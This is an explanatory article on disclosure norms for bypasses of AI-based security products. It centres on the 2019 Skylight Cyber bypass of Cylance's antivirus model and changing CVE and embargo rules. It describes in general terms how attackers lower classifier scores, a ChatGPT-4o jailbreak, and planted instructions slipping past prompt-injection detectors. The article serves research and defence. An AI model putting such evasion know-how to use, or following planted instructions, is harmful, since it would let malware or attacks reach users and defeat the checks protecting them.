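# Publishing bypasses of AI-based security products without notifying the vendor, and how disclosure norms differ from those for software vulnerabilities

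## How AI-based security products decide, and how software flaws are normally disclosed

Many security products, including antivirus programs, email filters and chatbot safeguards, now use a trained model to judge whether a file, message, prompt or action is harmful. Researchers regularly find ways to get harmful input past these products. Such a bypass is an unusual defect because the product misclassifies the input even though its code runs as its programmers wrote it.

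The security field has settled customs for disclosing software vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that an attacker can exploit to harm a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The finder usually tells the vendor privately and publishes later. Researchers and vendors disagree over whether someone who finds a bypass of an AI-based security product should give the vendor the same notice. Some finders have published first, as the researchers who defeated the Cylance antivirus product did in 2019.

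### From input to verdict

The model inside such a product is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, here usually "harmful" and "harmless". Its developers train it on examples rather than writing the sorting rule by hand. They collect a large set of inputs labeled with the correct category, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match those labels as closely as possible.

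The software first converts each new input into features, which are numbers that describe it. For a program file, these might be its size, the system functions it calls and how random its bytes look. For an email, they might be the age of the sender's domain and the number of links. In older designs, engineers pick the features. Neural networks take raw bytes or text and learn their own features during training, and even their developers often cannot say what a given feature represents.

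The model then combines the features into a score. In logistic regression, one of the simplest designs, it multiplies each feature x by a learned weight w, adds up the results together with a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

s = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b))

A large neural network replaces this formula's single sum with many layers of arithmetic, but it also produces a number like s. The product blocks the input if that number is at or above a threshold t, and otherwise lets it through.

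Choosing t is as much a business decision as a technical one. Some legitimate installers look a lot like malware, and because the scores of harmful and harmless inputs overlap in this way, no threshold separates them completely. A hypothetical mail filter might handle a million messages a day, of which 10,000 are harmful. At a strict threshold, it catches 99% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, so it misses 100 attacks and holds up 4,950 legitimate messages. At a looser threshold, it catches 95% and wrongly flags 0.05%, so it misses 500 attacks but holds up only 495 legitimate messages. Harmless traffic so outnumbers attacks that even a tiny rate of false alarms angers many customers.

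If the score is an honest probability that the input is harmful, the best threshold follows from the two costs. Blocking is worthwhile when the expected cost of letting the input through exceeds the expected cost of blocking it, which happens when

s > C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_miss)

A vendor that considers a missed attack 99 times as bad as a false alarm should block anything its product scores above 0.01, where the score is the estimated probability of an attack. If the vendor considers them equally bad, the threshold should be 0.5. Vendors accept some missed attacks when they choose a threshold, so a single miss doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong with the product.

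Averages like these describe past traffic, though, and attackers choose their inputs. Someone who learns which features lower the score can change those features and leave the harmful part of the file or message intact. A filter that misses 1% of attacks in testing may miss nearly all the attacks from that person. Some bypasses work on only a few inputs. A universal bypass is a single technique that works on most harmful inputs, and it can lower their scores so far that any threshold that caught them would also flag too many harmless inputs.

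AI-based security products differ mainly in what they examine. Malware classifiers examine program files before they run or monitor what programs do while running, and many of these classifiers run on the customer's own computer. Email filters assess a message's text, links, attachments and sender, then deliver it, send it to the junk folder or quarantine it. Prompt-injection detectors, which are newer, protect applications in which a language model reads web pages, documents or messages written by outsiders. They look for planted text meant to give the model instructions, which is hard to identify because instructions and ordinary content are both language. Developers of large language models also add separate safety classifiers that check the user's prompt, the model's answer or both. A jailbreak, which makes a model give help it was meant to refuse, may have to get past these classifiers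 as well as the model's own training.

Most vendors combine the model's score with hand-written rules, lists of trusted senders or programs, and human review of doubtful cases. A bypass can exploit how these parts interact.

### How researchers disclose software flaws

Disclosure of ordinary software flaws has a longer history. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once, so the vendor, users and attackers all learn of the flaw together. Its defenders argue that users can then protect themselves and that publicity pushes vendors to act on reports they would otherwise ignore. Under coordinated disclosure, which many people still call responsible disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. The time between the private report and publication is called the embargo.

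The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has the longest record as a go-between. In November 1988, the Morris worm, a self-copying program, spread across the early internet. According to Communications of the ACM, this led to the centre's creation, as the Computer Emergency Response Team, at the university's Software Engineering Institute on 14 November. The US military's research agency, DARPA (1988), announced it a month later as a service for the network's research users. Passing flaw reports between finders and vendors became a large part of its work. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, written by CERT/CC staff, describes the process as a loop in which whoever holds the information keeps asking what to do with it and who else to tell, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one".

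How long the loop may take was disputed early on. In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) announced on Bugtraq, a public mailing list for security flaws, that it would publish reports 45 days after receiving them, whether or not the vendor had a patch. It allowed exceptions, such as when attackers were already using the flaw. Government Technology reported at the time that CERT/CC would still withhold exploits, the code that shows how to use a flaw. The policy was a compromise between the two schools, since the vendor was notified but could not block publication. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still uses the 45-day period.

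An international standard, ISO/IEC 29147:2018, sets out how an organisation can receive these reports and publish information about fixes. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, summarises the vendor's side for beginners. The vendor follows the finder's steps to reproduce the problem, rates its severity, fixes it and keeps the finder informed. If the report does not describe a vulnerability, the vendor tells the finder so. Many vendors rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns answers to fixed questions into a number from 0 to 10. The questions include whether an attacker can act over a network, whether the attack needs an account or needs a user to click something, and how badly it damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. A score of 9 or more counts as critical.

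The next step is publication, when the vendor or the coordinator files a record in CVE, the public catalogue that gives each recognised vulnerability an identifier such as CVE-2020-27930. In the process that CERT/CC lays out for vendors, the record then passes to the US National Vulnerability Database. The identifier lets people at different organisations, such as a hospital and a software supplier, be sure they are discussing the same flaw.

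The best-known disclosure deadline is 90 days, which Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, popularized. Google Project Zero (2019) says its researchers had previously let vendors set the timing for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some reports never led to a fix. Results improved once the team set deadlines. By July 2025 it had reported 2,131 vulnerabilities under the 90-day rule and published only 95 of them without a patch, so vendors had fixed 95.5% in time. That figure probably overstates how often the industry as a whole fixes flaws in time, because the team acknowledges that some vendors prioritized its reports over others that carried no deadline.

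From 2021, Google Project Zero followed a "90+30" rule. If a vendor shipped a patch within 90 days, the team waited 30 days after the patch before publishing technical details, so that users had time to install it. Under its *90+30 policy*, a patch on day 47 meant publication on day 77, and a patch on day 83 meant publication on day 113. In July 2025, the team said it would also publish an early notice about a week after reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025). The notice would give the vendor's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. It was meant for companies that build another firm's code into their own products and often did not know that a fix was coming.

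On 13 November 2026, *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) replaced Project Zero's 90+30 rule with a single deadline. Project Zero now publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not it has been fixed. The period drops to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Under the 90-day deadline, users get more time before the details appear if the vendor patches early. A patch on day 10 used to give them 30 days and now gives them 80, but a patch on day 83 now gives them only a week.

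### What the norm takes for granted

Disclosure customs differ in how many days the finder waits before publishing, but they all treat a flaw as faulty lines of code that an engineer can find and replace with a patch. Once users have installed the patch, the finder can publish in full, because the details don't help an attacker against anyone who has updated.

In *Security bugs*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, kernel developers require each report to include a reproducer, which is a way to trigger the problem and confirm that it happened. Without one, they cannot tell whether a fix works. They do not count an issue as a security bug if nobody can reproduce it.

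Even for ordinary software, it is not always clear when a flaw has been fixed. Willis's early notices were a response to fixes that existed upstream but had not reached anyone's phone. Silvanovich describes repeated exchanges with vendors over whether a bug counts as fixed, especially in code that runs out of public view and never ships to users. Project Zero will still track fixes, but publication no longer depends on whether a bug counts as fixed. It is even harder to say when a trained model's mistake has been fixed, because there is no faulty line of code to replace.

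Under the usual disclosure norm, the finder keeps a flaw private in exchange for a fix. When a vendor calls a report invalid or declines to fix the problem, Google Project Zero publishes the technical details and treats the matter as an ordinary bug that anyone may discuss. A vendor who says a bypass is not a vulnerability but still requests an embargo is asking the finder to stay silent without offering a fix in return.

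### Embargoes under strain in 2026

An embargo protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw, and AI tools have made that unsafe to assume. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst, reported a critical flaw in an online shop in April 2026 and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. He also used a language model to turn the published patches for React, a widely used web framework, into a working exploit in half an hour, a task that used to take skilled people days.

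The same article covers Dirty Frag, a Linux kernel flaw. Its finder, Hyunwoo Kim, had agreed to a five-day embargo with Linux distributors, but it lasted only a few hours. Other people had independently found the same class of flaw and published it. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft saw attackers using the flaw within a day.

Anand's experience is one anecdote, but people who handle far more reports describe the same pattern. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in targets that used to yield a few a year. Anthropic, an AI company, uses its own models to search other people's software, and its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that independent rediscovery is rising. Neither source measures how often two parties find the same bug. Duplicate reports also leave out attackers who find a bug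 and keep quiet, so any figure for them is a guess.

Patching has not kept up with disclosure. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, about one in eight.

Both organisations have responded by shortening the embargo. For reports made from 1 January 2027, Anthropic cuts its 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest. Silvanovich rejects severity as a guide to timing because it affects how much harm a flaw can do, not how soon an attacker will find it. That seems right, though a maintainer with forty open reports still has to decide which to fix first. Silvanovich also considers the old 30-day wait after a patch pointless when attackers can work out the flaw from the patch almost at once. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*,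 Anthropic will generally still withhold full technical details for 30 days after a patch to give users time to update. In June 2025, rather than shorten its timelines, OpenAI left them open-ended by default because it expected its models to find more and harder bugs that would take longer to fix (*Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, 2025).

ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects shorter deadlines to make software maintainers burn out and give up. Vendors that Project Zero consulted worried that a firm with no hope of meeting a deadline may stop trying. Partly for that reason, Project Zero is shortening its deadline in stages over fourteen months.

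Some maintainers have questioned whether to keep embargoes at all. On 28 April 2026, Jeremy Stanley wrote on the open-source security mailing list oss-security that he was tempted to assume that others could trivially find any bug a researcher had found with a language model, and to stop pretending that secrecy helped. Dahlman (2026) answered in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that it depends on the cost of the search, distinguishing a bug that a small model finds on a desktop computer from one that took Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars of computing to find. He added that dropping embargoes does not speed up fixes, because it turns every report into an emergency and interrupts the few people who can write the patch.

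Three weeks later another participant called public reporting absurd because it helps attackers and puts maintainers under time pressure. Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that secrecy also has drawbacks, since working under embargo is slow and the secrecy is useless if an attacker finds the same bug by running the same tool. He took duplicate reports as a sign that a bug is already partly public.

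The Linux kernel's developers went furthest. In early May Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, proposed treating any security bug found by AI as public. He meant bugs that more or less standard tools can find and excluded "nation-state level efforts", a distinction close to Dahlman's. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, agreed "violently" after weeks of duplicate reports. Peisach (2026), in *Documentation*, objected that a bug anyone could find is still hard to find until somebody points to it. He drew the opposite lesson from Dirty Frag, arguing that once the embargo had failed, a public code page and a dedicated website drew attention to a flaw that had no patch. He asked whether the rule could at least be temporary, since a codebase has a finite number of bugs.

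Under a rule introduced with Linux 7.1, anyone who identifies a kernel bug with AI help must treat it as public, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*. The rule exists because, in the security team's experience, several researchers find such bugs at once, often on the same day. Reporters should tell the public list that a reproducer exists but leave it out of the message, and maintainers can ask for it if they need it. For bugs that are still secret, the developers will withhold a finished fix for at most seven days, or fourteen in exceptional cases.

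## The 2019 Cylance case: a bypass published before the vendor was told

On 18 July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, two researchers in Sydney, published a technique that got most of the malware they tried past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product built around a trained model. Ashkenazy was chief executive of the security firm Skylight Cyber, and Zini was its chief technology officer. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), Ashkenazy took the finding to Motherboard, Vice's technology site, before he contacted the vendor, BlackBerry Cylance.

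Cylance, which BlackBerry had recently bought for $1.4 billion, depended on the model for its business. Older antivirus programs depend on signatures, patterns that match known malware and need constant updating. Cylance claimed that its product could recognise malicious files two years before anyone wrote them. Ryan Permeh, the company's founder and chief scientist, told Motherboard that the product also used signatures and hand-written rules, but that the model took precedence. The company retrained the model only about every six months.

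Ashkenazy and Zini wanted to test a product that relied almost entirely on AI. Ashkenazy said in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that Symantec and Trend Micro used too many older methods, and that CrowdStrike's product was harder to get. Cylance's was easy to download, and the company was respected enough for a bypass to make the point. The two men analyzed the product, developed the bypass and wrote the blog post in about a week.

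They found that the model gave too much weight to content that an attacker could add to a malicious file. Ashkenazy thought the bias came from Cylance's efforts to stop the product from flagging certain legitimate programs.

### How much malware got through

Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) is the fullest account of the tests. The researchers began with the ten most common malware programs of May 2019, as listed by the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit. All ten got past Cylance's product. The researchers then collected 384 malicious files from online repositories. The published figures differ from this point on.

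SecurityWeek's *Researchers Claim They Bypassed Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus* put the success rate at over 83%, and Vice put it at about 84%. Both figures probably reflect the same count, 322 of 384 files (83.9%). A stronger version of the technique raised the rate to 88.54%, or 340 files, which the researchers' summary rounds up to "close to 90%". The product scored files from −1 for the most malicious to 1 for the most harmless. Vice reported that the average score in the larger test rose from −0.92 to 0.63, so most files passed well beyond the threshold. Some files that the product still caught also scored much higher than before.

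On 1 August, the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gave two more figures, a reported success rate of "approximately 85%" and a rate of 50% from Cylance's internal testing. CERT/CC did not describe the files Cylance tested, so it is unclear whether Cylance used harder samples, a weaker version of the technique or a different way of counting. CERT/CC didn't think the gap mattered much, because an attacker would need little effort either way. An attacker who fails with one file can try another, and if each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, four in a row would all fail only about 6% of the time.

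### Why Skylight gave no notice

Zini told SecurityWeek that he and Ashkenazy saw the finding as "a bypass, for which disclosure is less common", and not as a software vulnerability. Ashkenazy described it to several reporters as a "passive bypass". He told Integris, an IT services company that wrote about the case for its customers, that he and Zini would have reported a software vulnerability. Skylight therefore accepted the norm of notifying vendors privately first, and its whole case for not doing so was that the norm didn't cover a bypass.

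Zini was right that people often published this kind of work without warning anyone, and among academics who study attacks on machine learning it was normal practice. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), who worked at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, called it a "zero notification paradigm", meaning that researchers post their results without first warning those who develop or use the algorithm. They predicted that this practice would conflict with coordinated disclosure once the flaws turned up in widely used products.

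Ashkenazy and Zini were not from that academic world, though. By their own account, they were "not AI experts" but had long experience of getting files past antivirus products. They wrote in their post that their earlier bypasses had each been specific to one malicious file and had taken time and skill, whereas this time the same simple treatment worked on almost any file. A disclosure custom that developed around one-off evasions doesn't obviously cover a technique they advertised as general.

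Skylight's Ashkenazy also told SearchSecurity that the research was about "the concept of pure AI defense", and that Cylance "just happened to be the test subject". He wanted to counter the belief that AI was a complete solution, and he recommended combining models with older methods of detection. He thought Cylance's engineers had done a decent job. This explains why he wanted an audience, but the post exposed Cylance's customers whatever its wider subject, and it is hard to see why the argument could not have waited a few weeks.

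His better defence was that Skylight had held back the working details. The July post described the research at length but left out what someone would need to repeat the bypass directly. Vice reported that Skylight did this to give Cylance a chance to fix the problem before criminals used it. Skylight gave Cylance the missing information after publishing. Zini went further, telling SecurityWeek that they had never intended to make it public.

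### The vendor's answer

BlackBerry Cylance first told SecurityWeek that researchers had disclosed an "unvalidated potential bypass" without prior notification, and that a misconfiguration on their side might be the cause. It soon issued a second statement, which SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance’s AI-based AV solution* dates to the day of publication. In that statement, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed the problem and promised customers an automatic hotfix within a few days.

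On Sunday 21 July, BlackBerry Cylance gave details of three changes. It had added checks to the parser, the part of the program that extracts features from a file, to detect manipulated features and keep them from affecting the score. It had adjusted the model to detect when some features carried disproportionate weight, and it had removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. The company had already updated the scoring on its own servers, and the software on customers' computers would be updated "in the next few days".

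Before the fix, Ashkenazy and Permeh had disagreed about how hard it would be. Permeh expected retraining to be quick once he had the details. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that Cylance could rush out a blocklist, which attackers would easily defeat, but that removing the bias would take new features, a retrained model and careful testing. He doubted that Cylance could do it without bringing back the false alarms that had caused the bias. The fix Cylance announced went well beyond a blocklist and arrived in three days, but the company did not publish the fix's effect on false alarms.

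In its announcement, BlackBerry Cylance also disputed Skylight's claim that the bypass was universal. The company said the technique bypassed only one of the product's anti-malware components "in certain circumstances". SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* described this as an attempt to play down the problem.

The two sides seem to have meant different things. Skylight claimed that one simple method worked on almost any malicious file. The vendor was referring to the whole product, which also included memory defence, script control and device control, one of which might still stop a file that got past the model. Both claims could therefore be true. However, Skylight had anticipated this objection and run modified malware on virtual machines with CylancePROTECT installed, and nothing stopped it.

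That result may have depended on the settings. Integris passed on Cylance's advice to switch memory protection and script control to blocking mode, which suggests that some customers were running the product without blocking turned on. The phrase "certain circumstances" would be reasonable if it referred to these settings, but it is harder to defend if it referred to files, because the technique worked half the time in Cylance's own tests.

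BlackBerry Cylance disputed the scale of the problem but accepted the label "vulnerability", which Skylight had refused. Its post of 21 July includes the heading "What is the Vulnerability?" and closes with a note on coordinated disclosure, thanking researchers who "responsibly disclose vulnerabilities" and encouraging them to contact the company directly. Cylance was thus describing the finding as something researchers should report privately. A vendor can easily take that position after the fact, but Cylance also treated the finding as a vulnerability in practice by fixing it and explaining it publicly.

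### The critics, and Cylance's own record

Much of the criticism of Skylight came from people who thought it had found something real. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, granted that the researchers "did have a point" but called the way they disclosed it "completely irresponsible". He thought they had won attention but damaged their credibility. He also gave a reason that is unusual in this debate, that private notice helps researchers avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, such as a bet against the company's shares. He offered no evidence that Skylight had such a conflict.

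Integris made the more familiar complaint that publishing first puts the product's users at risk. Integris sold layered security and described itself as a fan of Cylance, so it was not neutral, but it agreed with Skylight that no single product is enough. Other specialists were more interested in the finding than in how it was disclosed. Martijn Grooten, the editor of Virus Bulletin, which tests antivirus products, told Motherboard that the work was impressive and the result unsurprising.

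Less than three years earlier, Cylance had been the researcher rather than the vendor in a similar argument. On 4 November 2016, four days before the US presidential election, Cylance (2016) released a video of its researchers changing the vote counts on a Sequoia AVC Edge Mk1 voting machine. The attack needed physical access to the machine. According to Cylance's press release, more than 8 million registered voters lived in precincts that used the model.

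Unlike Skylight, Cylance told the manufacturer before it published. It can't have given much warning, since its press release dates the discovery to that same week. Stuart McClure, the chief executive, would not say when the conversation took place, according to CyberScoop's *Old voting machine vulnerability sparks new round of outrage*. Matt Tait, a former Google security researcher, called the release "blatantly unethical" and estimated that testing and deploying a fix would take several weeks. John Sebes, of the election technology project TrustTheVote, thought even four weeks might be too short, because any change to a voting machine also has to go through an accredited laboratory and government certification. Several experts added that the weakness was already known. Academic reviewers had described similar attacks in 2007.

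Cylance's defence was much like Skylight's. It had withheld the technical details, and it believed the public needed to hear the message. Ryan Smith, its vice president of research, told Computerworld that people had discussed the flaws for years without doing anything about them, and that they would pay attention during an election. Cylance also advised polling places to watch who gets near the machines and check the tamper-evident seals, which officials could do without a patch.

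None of this makes Skylight's choice right, and Cylance, which BlackBerry owned in 2019, could have changed its position since 2016. But the comparison shows that notifying a vendor can accomplish little by itself. The maker of the voting machines was notified but had no realistic chance of a fix before the vote, whereas Cylance updated its servers over a weekend despite having had no advance notice.

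### The CERT/CC note

On 1 August, two weeks after Skylight's post, CERT/CC published Vulnerability Note VU#489481 about the problem. CERT/CC listed Cylance as affected and thanked Skylight "for publishing about this vulnerability". The note has no CVE identifier or severity score.

A CERT/CC note can lack a CVE identifier because, as Spring and colleagues explain, CERT/CC can write notes about flaws outside the CVE catalogue's scope. Jonathan Spring and Allen Householder, who both worked on the paper, had written the Cylance note. The paper also quotes a rule from the 2020 edition of the CVE programme's guidance, under which an issue must count as a vulnerability if the product's owner considers it one. BlackBerry Cylance had repeatedly used the word "vulnerability", so the finding would have qualified under that rule, although the edition came out after the event and somebody still has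 to assign a number to a qualifying flaw. The case eventually got an identifier from a different catalogue, the AI Vulnerability Database, which lists it as AVID-2023-V004 and names both the business product and the home edition, Cylance Smart Antivirus (AVID, 2023).

CERT/CC was less confident in the fix than Cylance was. In a statement included in the note, Cylance says it learned of the flaw on 18 July and has "fully remediated" it. CERT/CC wrote that the patch should block the particular material Skylight had used and make similar bypasses harder to find, but that it was unclear whether the patch covered all similar methods that were just as easy. It did "not expect an easy solution", because the flaw was an example of a weakness common to machine-learning models. Even after Cylance had removed the worst features, CERT/CC wrote, attackers could "almost certainly" exploit those that remained.

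This forecast relied on an analogy with face recognition and the vision systems of self-driving cars, where researchers had fooled similar neural networks. CERT/CC acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files made such networks harder to fool. It advised customers to apply the patch and also use workarounds, such as another layer of detection at the mail server or on the network. It also thought security vendors should keep their signatures and rules alongside their models, which was much the same advice as Skylight's.

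According to the note, any product that had connected to Cylance's services since 21 July should have received the patch silently. On that day, however, Cylance had promised to update customers' computers over the following days, so some machines probably stayed exposed for longer than the note implies.

### The withheld details come out

On 7 September, Ashkenazy and Zini presented their work at BSides Sydney, a security conference, and published material they had withheld in July, including what someone would need to reproduce the bypass. In an update to the original post, Skylight Cyber reported that the technique still worked on the home edition. Cylance had told the researchers that the business edition was fixed, but they had been unable to verify this and asked readers with a copy to check.

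This is the hardest part of the episode to defend by Skylight's own standards. In July, when accused of endangering customers, the firm replied that it was withholding the details, and Zini said it had never planned to publish them. Seven weeks later it published them while stating that one of the two products was still open to attack. Home users are also the least likely to have a second layer of protection or to hear about a conference talk in Sydney.

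The vendor had known about the problem for 51 days, which is not especially short by the standards of ordinary disclosure. CERT/CC's deadline is 45 days and Project Zero's is 90. But vendors know those deadlines in advance, and Skylight's update doesn't mention setting one.

If Skylight's test of the home edition was right, Cylance's claim of full remediation at the end of July was either mistaken or covered only the business product.

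There is better evidence for the business product, although it comes from a test the vendor requested. In September, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) published the result of that test, which was done by the independent firm SE Labs. SE Labs took samples of common and damaging malware, changed them using Skylight's techniques and others that might attract an attacker, and exposed the updated CylancePROTECT to them. The product caught every variation. Cylance's summary does not give the number of files, and the product could miss variations that SE Labs didn't try. Still, SE Labs tested the fix directly, while CERT/CC had only an analogy to go on. The result doesn't conflict with Skylight's report, which was about the other edition.

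### What earlier notice could have changed

Cylance updated its servers three days after it heard of the bypass and expected to update customers' computers a few days after that, so two weeks' private warning would probably have protected most business customers before the headlines appeared. Cylance might not have moved as fast without the headlines, though. Project Zero found vendors slow to act until it began setting deadlines, and a private report from an unfamiliar firm in Sydney might have waited in a queue. A private report with a firm publication date would have kept most of the pressure on Cylance to act quickly.

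The days before the fix were risky even though the working details had not been published. Two self-described AI novices had found the bypass in a week, starting from nothing. An attacker who read the July post knew that the bypass existed, roughly where the model was weak and how the researchers had searched. CERT/CC's note does not mention any attacks, and there may have been none. But on 18 July customers could not have known whether attacks would follow, and the vendor had not told them which settings to change until the fix arrived.

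With a week or two of notice, the two sides might also have exchanged samples and found out why one measured 50% and the other 88.54%, and whether the product's other components stopped the files that the model let through. Cylance would not have had to begin by suggesting that the researchers had misconfigured its product.

Private notice to Cylance would not have removed the underlying weakness. If CERT/CC was right, the model would have remained open to similar manipulation after any embargo of normal length. Private notice also would not have warned other vendors, although CERT/CC expected Skylight's method of finding the weak features to work on their products too.

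Criminals may not have needed Skylight's post to learn the technique. In early 2020 Vitali Kremez, head of the research group SentinelLabs, compared TrickBot's methods for evading machine-learning engines to the Cylance bypass. The BleepingComputer article that quoted him, which a user copied to the MalwareTips forum, described the general practice as already common. TechRadar reported that tools for disguising Emotet, another widespread malware family, also used it. Neither report traces the practice to Skylight's post or shows how many attackers had the idea before July 2019.

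A warning before 18 July would have helped home users only if Cylance had used the time to fix the home edition too. By Skylight's account, Cylance still had not fixed it seven weeks after publication. Home users' exposure in September depended more on whether Skylight checked that edition, found it still vulnerable and released the details anyway.

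## Deciding whether a finding is a bypass, a software vulnerability or both

Skylight called its 2019 finding a bypass, while Cylance called it a vulnerability, and each had something to gain from its choice of term. A finder who wants to publish immediately has a reason to say "bypass". A vendor may prefer "vulnerability" when it wants the finder to keep quiet, and a milder term when it wants to close the report. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that vendors also differ widely in whether and how they acknowledge vulnerabilities specific to AI. A finder does better to examine the finding before adopting anyone's term for it.

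### Questions to ask about the finding

The finder first needs evidence that the product is failing more often than it ordinarily does. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) point out that, unlike a flaw in traditional software, a problem in a machine-learning model has to meet a threshold of statistical validity. Suppose a vendor says that its product catches 99% of malware, and a finder gets 2 altered files out of 100 past it. A product that performed exactly as advertised would miss two or more files in a batch of 100 about 26% of the time, so the result shows very little. If 60 files get through, chance can't explain it. The finder should also test the same files unaltered, in case they were harder to detect than the vendor's own test files.

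If the effect is real, the next question is whether the code broke its specification or the model erred within it. The code is at fault if the program misreads the file, or reaches the right verdict but fails to act on it. If every step ran as written and the score was still wrong, the model erred. This distinction is somewhat imprecise because nobody specifies what score a trained model should give a particular file. The closest thing to a specification is what the vendor has promised its customers.

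A ChatGPT jailbreak shows how the two kinds of failure can mix. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) reports that staff reproduced it several times in a row. ChatGPT removed their prompt for breaching its usage policies, then answered it anyway. On that account, some check flagged the prompt correctly but the product didn't block the answer, which is closer to a design fault than to a classification error by a model.

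The finder should then ask whether the attacker gains access or only avoids detection. Malware that evades an antivirus program can do only what it could have done on a computer without that program. The finding is therefore a bypass if the attack would work just as well without the product, and a software vulnerability if the attack works only because the product is installed. SOC Prime's *FalconFlank Exposes CrowdStrike Falcon Privilege Escalation Risk* (2026) describes a clear example of a software vulnerability, in which an attacker uses a repair feature of CrowdStrike's security software to gain higher privileges on a Windows computer.

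The check is a poor guide to how much harm follows. Suppose a language model reads incoming email and can also send files, and its only protection is a prompt-injection detector. Someone who gets planted instructions past the detector may then control what the model does with those files. That would be a break-in for the customer, even though the finding counts only as a bypass of the detector.

One way to classify a finding is to ask whether a single change can remove the flaw. Spring and colleagues distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which reduces the impact but leaves the weakness in place. Blocking the finder's own samples is a mitigation at best. A finder can check which one the vendor has delivered by trying new variations on the same idea, as SE Labs did with Cylance's update.

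The remaining question is whether the weakness is specific to one product or shared by a whole class of models. A finder can sometimes answer it by trying the same technique on a competitor's product or by reasoning about the cause. For example, a badly chosen feature is one vendor's problem, but all current language models have trouble telling instructions from content.

A finding is a software vulnerability if it involves faulty code or gives the attacker access they didn't have before. A model error that only helps the attacker avoid detection is a bypass. A finding is both if a fault in the code or design makes the model much easier to fool. How easy the problem is to fix and how many products it affects don't change the label, but they show who could act on a warning.

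### What the official definitions cover

The definitions in use are broader than this test. CERT/CC, as quoted by Spring and colleagues, defines a vulnerability as any conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy", including those caused by design decisions or changes in the environment. An antivirus product's implicit policy is presumably that malware doesn't run, so the definition, taken literally, would count every failure to detect a malicious file as a vulnerability.

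The CVE programme uses the same words about security policy and adds the usual test of harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, bind the organisations that assign CVE identifiers, known as CNAs. Under rule 4.1.6, a CNA should not treat the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability. Exceptions include a detection technique that is "fundamentally ineffective" and a specific vulnerability in how a product implements the technique.

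Most bypasses of AI-based security products fall under the general rule, but universal bypasses are harder to classify. If one simple modification gets most malware past a model, as Skylight's did, someone could fairly call the model fundamentally ineffective against anybody who knows the modification, while the vendor could point to its good record against everybody else. The rule sets no percentage that would settle this. It is also a recommendation, since the programme reserves "must not" for prohibitions, and under another rule, a CNA that can't reach a clear decision should err on the side of assigning an identifier. Two CNAs could therefore follow the rules and reach different decisions about the same finding.

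Several other rules bear on these cases:

- A CNA may not decide on the type of technology alone, so "it's machine learning" is no ground for refusal.
- A CNA should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists.
- The 2020 rule that an issue counts as a vulnerability if the supplier says so is now only a recommendation.

A vendor's denial that a finding is a vulnerability is less decisive than its agreement, and the next step depends on whether the finding is public. If it is public and the responsible CNA refuses to assign an identifier or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising organisation has to make its own determination. If the finding is still private and the CNA sees no vulnerability, the finder has to go through a dispute procedure. A finder whose vendor rejects the label can therefore get an outside opinion more easily after publishing, although the programme surely didn't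 intend to reward early publication.

The programme reached this position slowly. Board minutes from July 2023 gave a model training issue as an example of something that is not a vulnerability (CVE Program, 2023). In spring 2024, workshop participants went through examples and saw no reason to deny identifiers to vulnerabilities in large language models (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Notes*, 2024), but this left open which problems in a language model are vulnerabilities. Workshop notes from that October presented the new technology-neutral rules as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!" (CVE Program, 2024). By January 2025, the programme's AI working group had surveyed opinion on when to assign identifiers, with "surprisingly mixed results" (CVE Program, 2025). By October 2025, the group had a draft playbook stating that most issues arise in the applications built around models (CVE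 Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2025).

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE entries from 2021 to 2025 and classified only about 0.52% of them, fewer than 700, as attacks on models.

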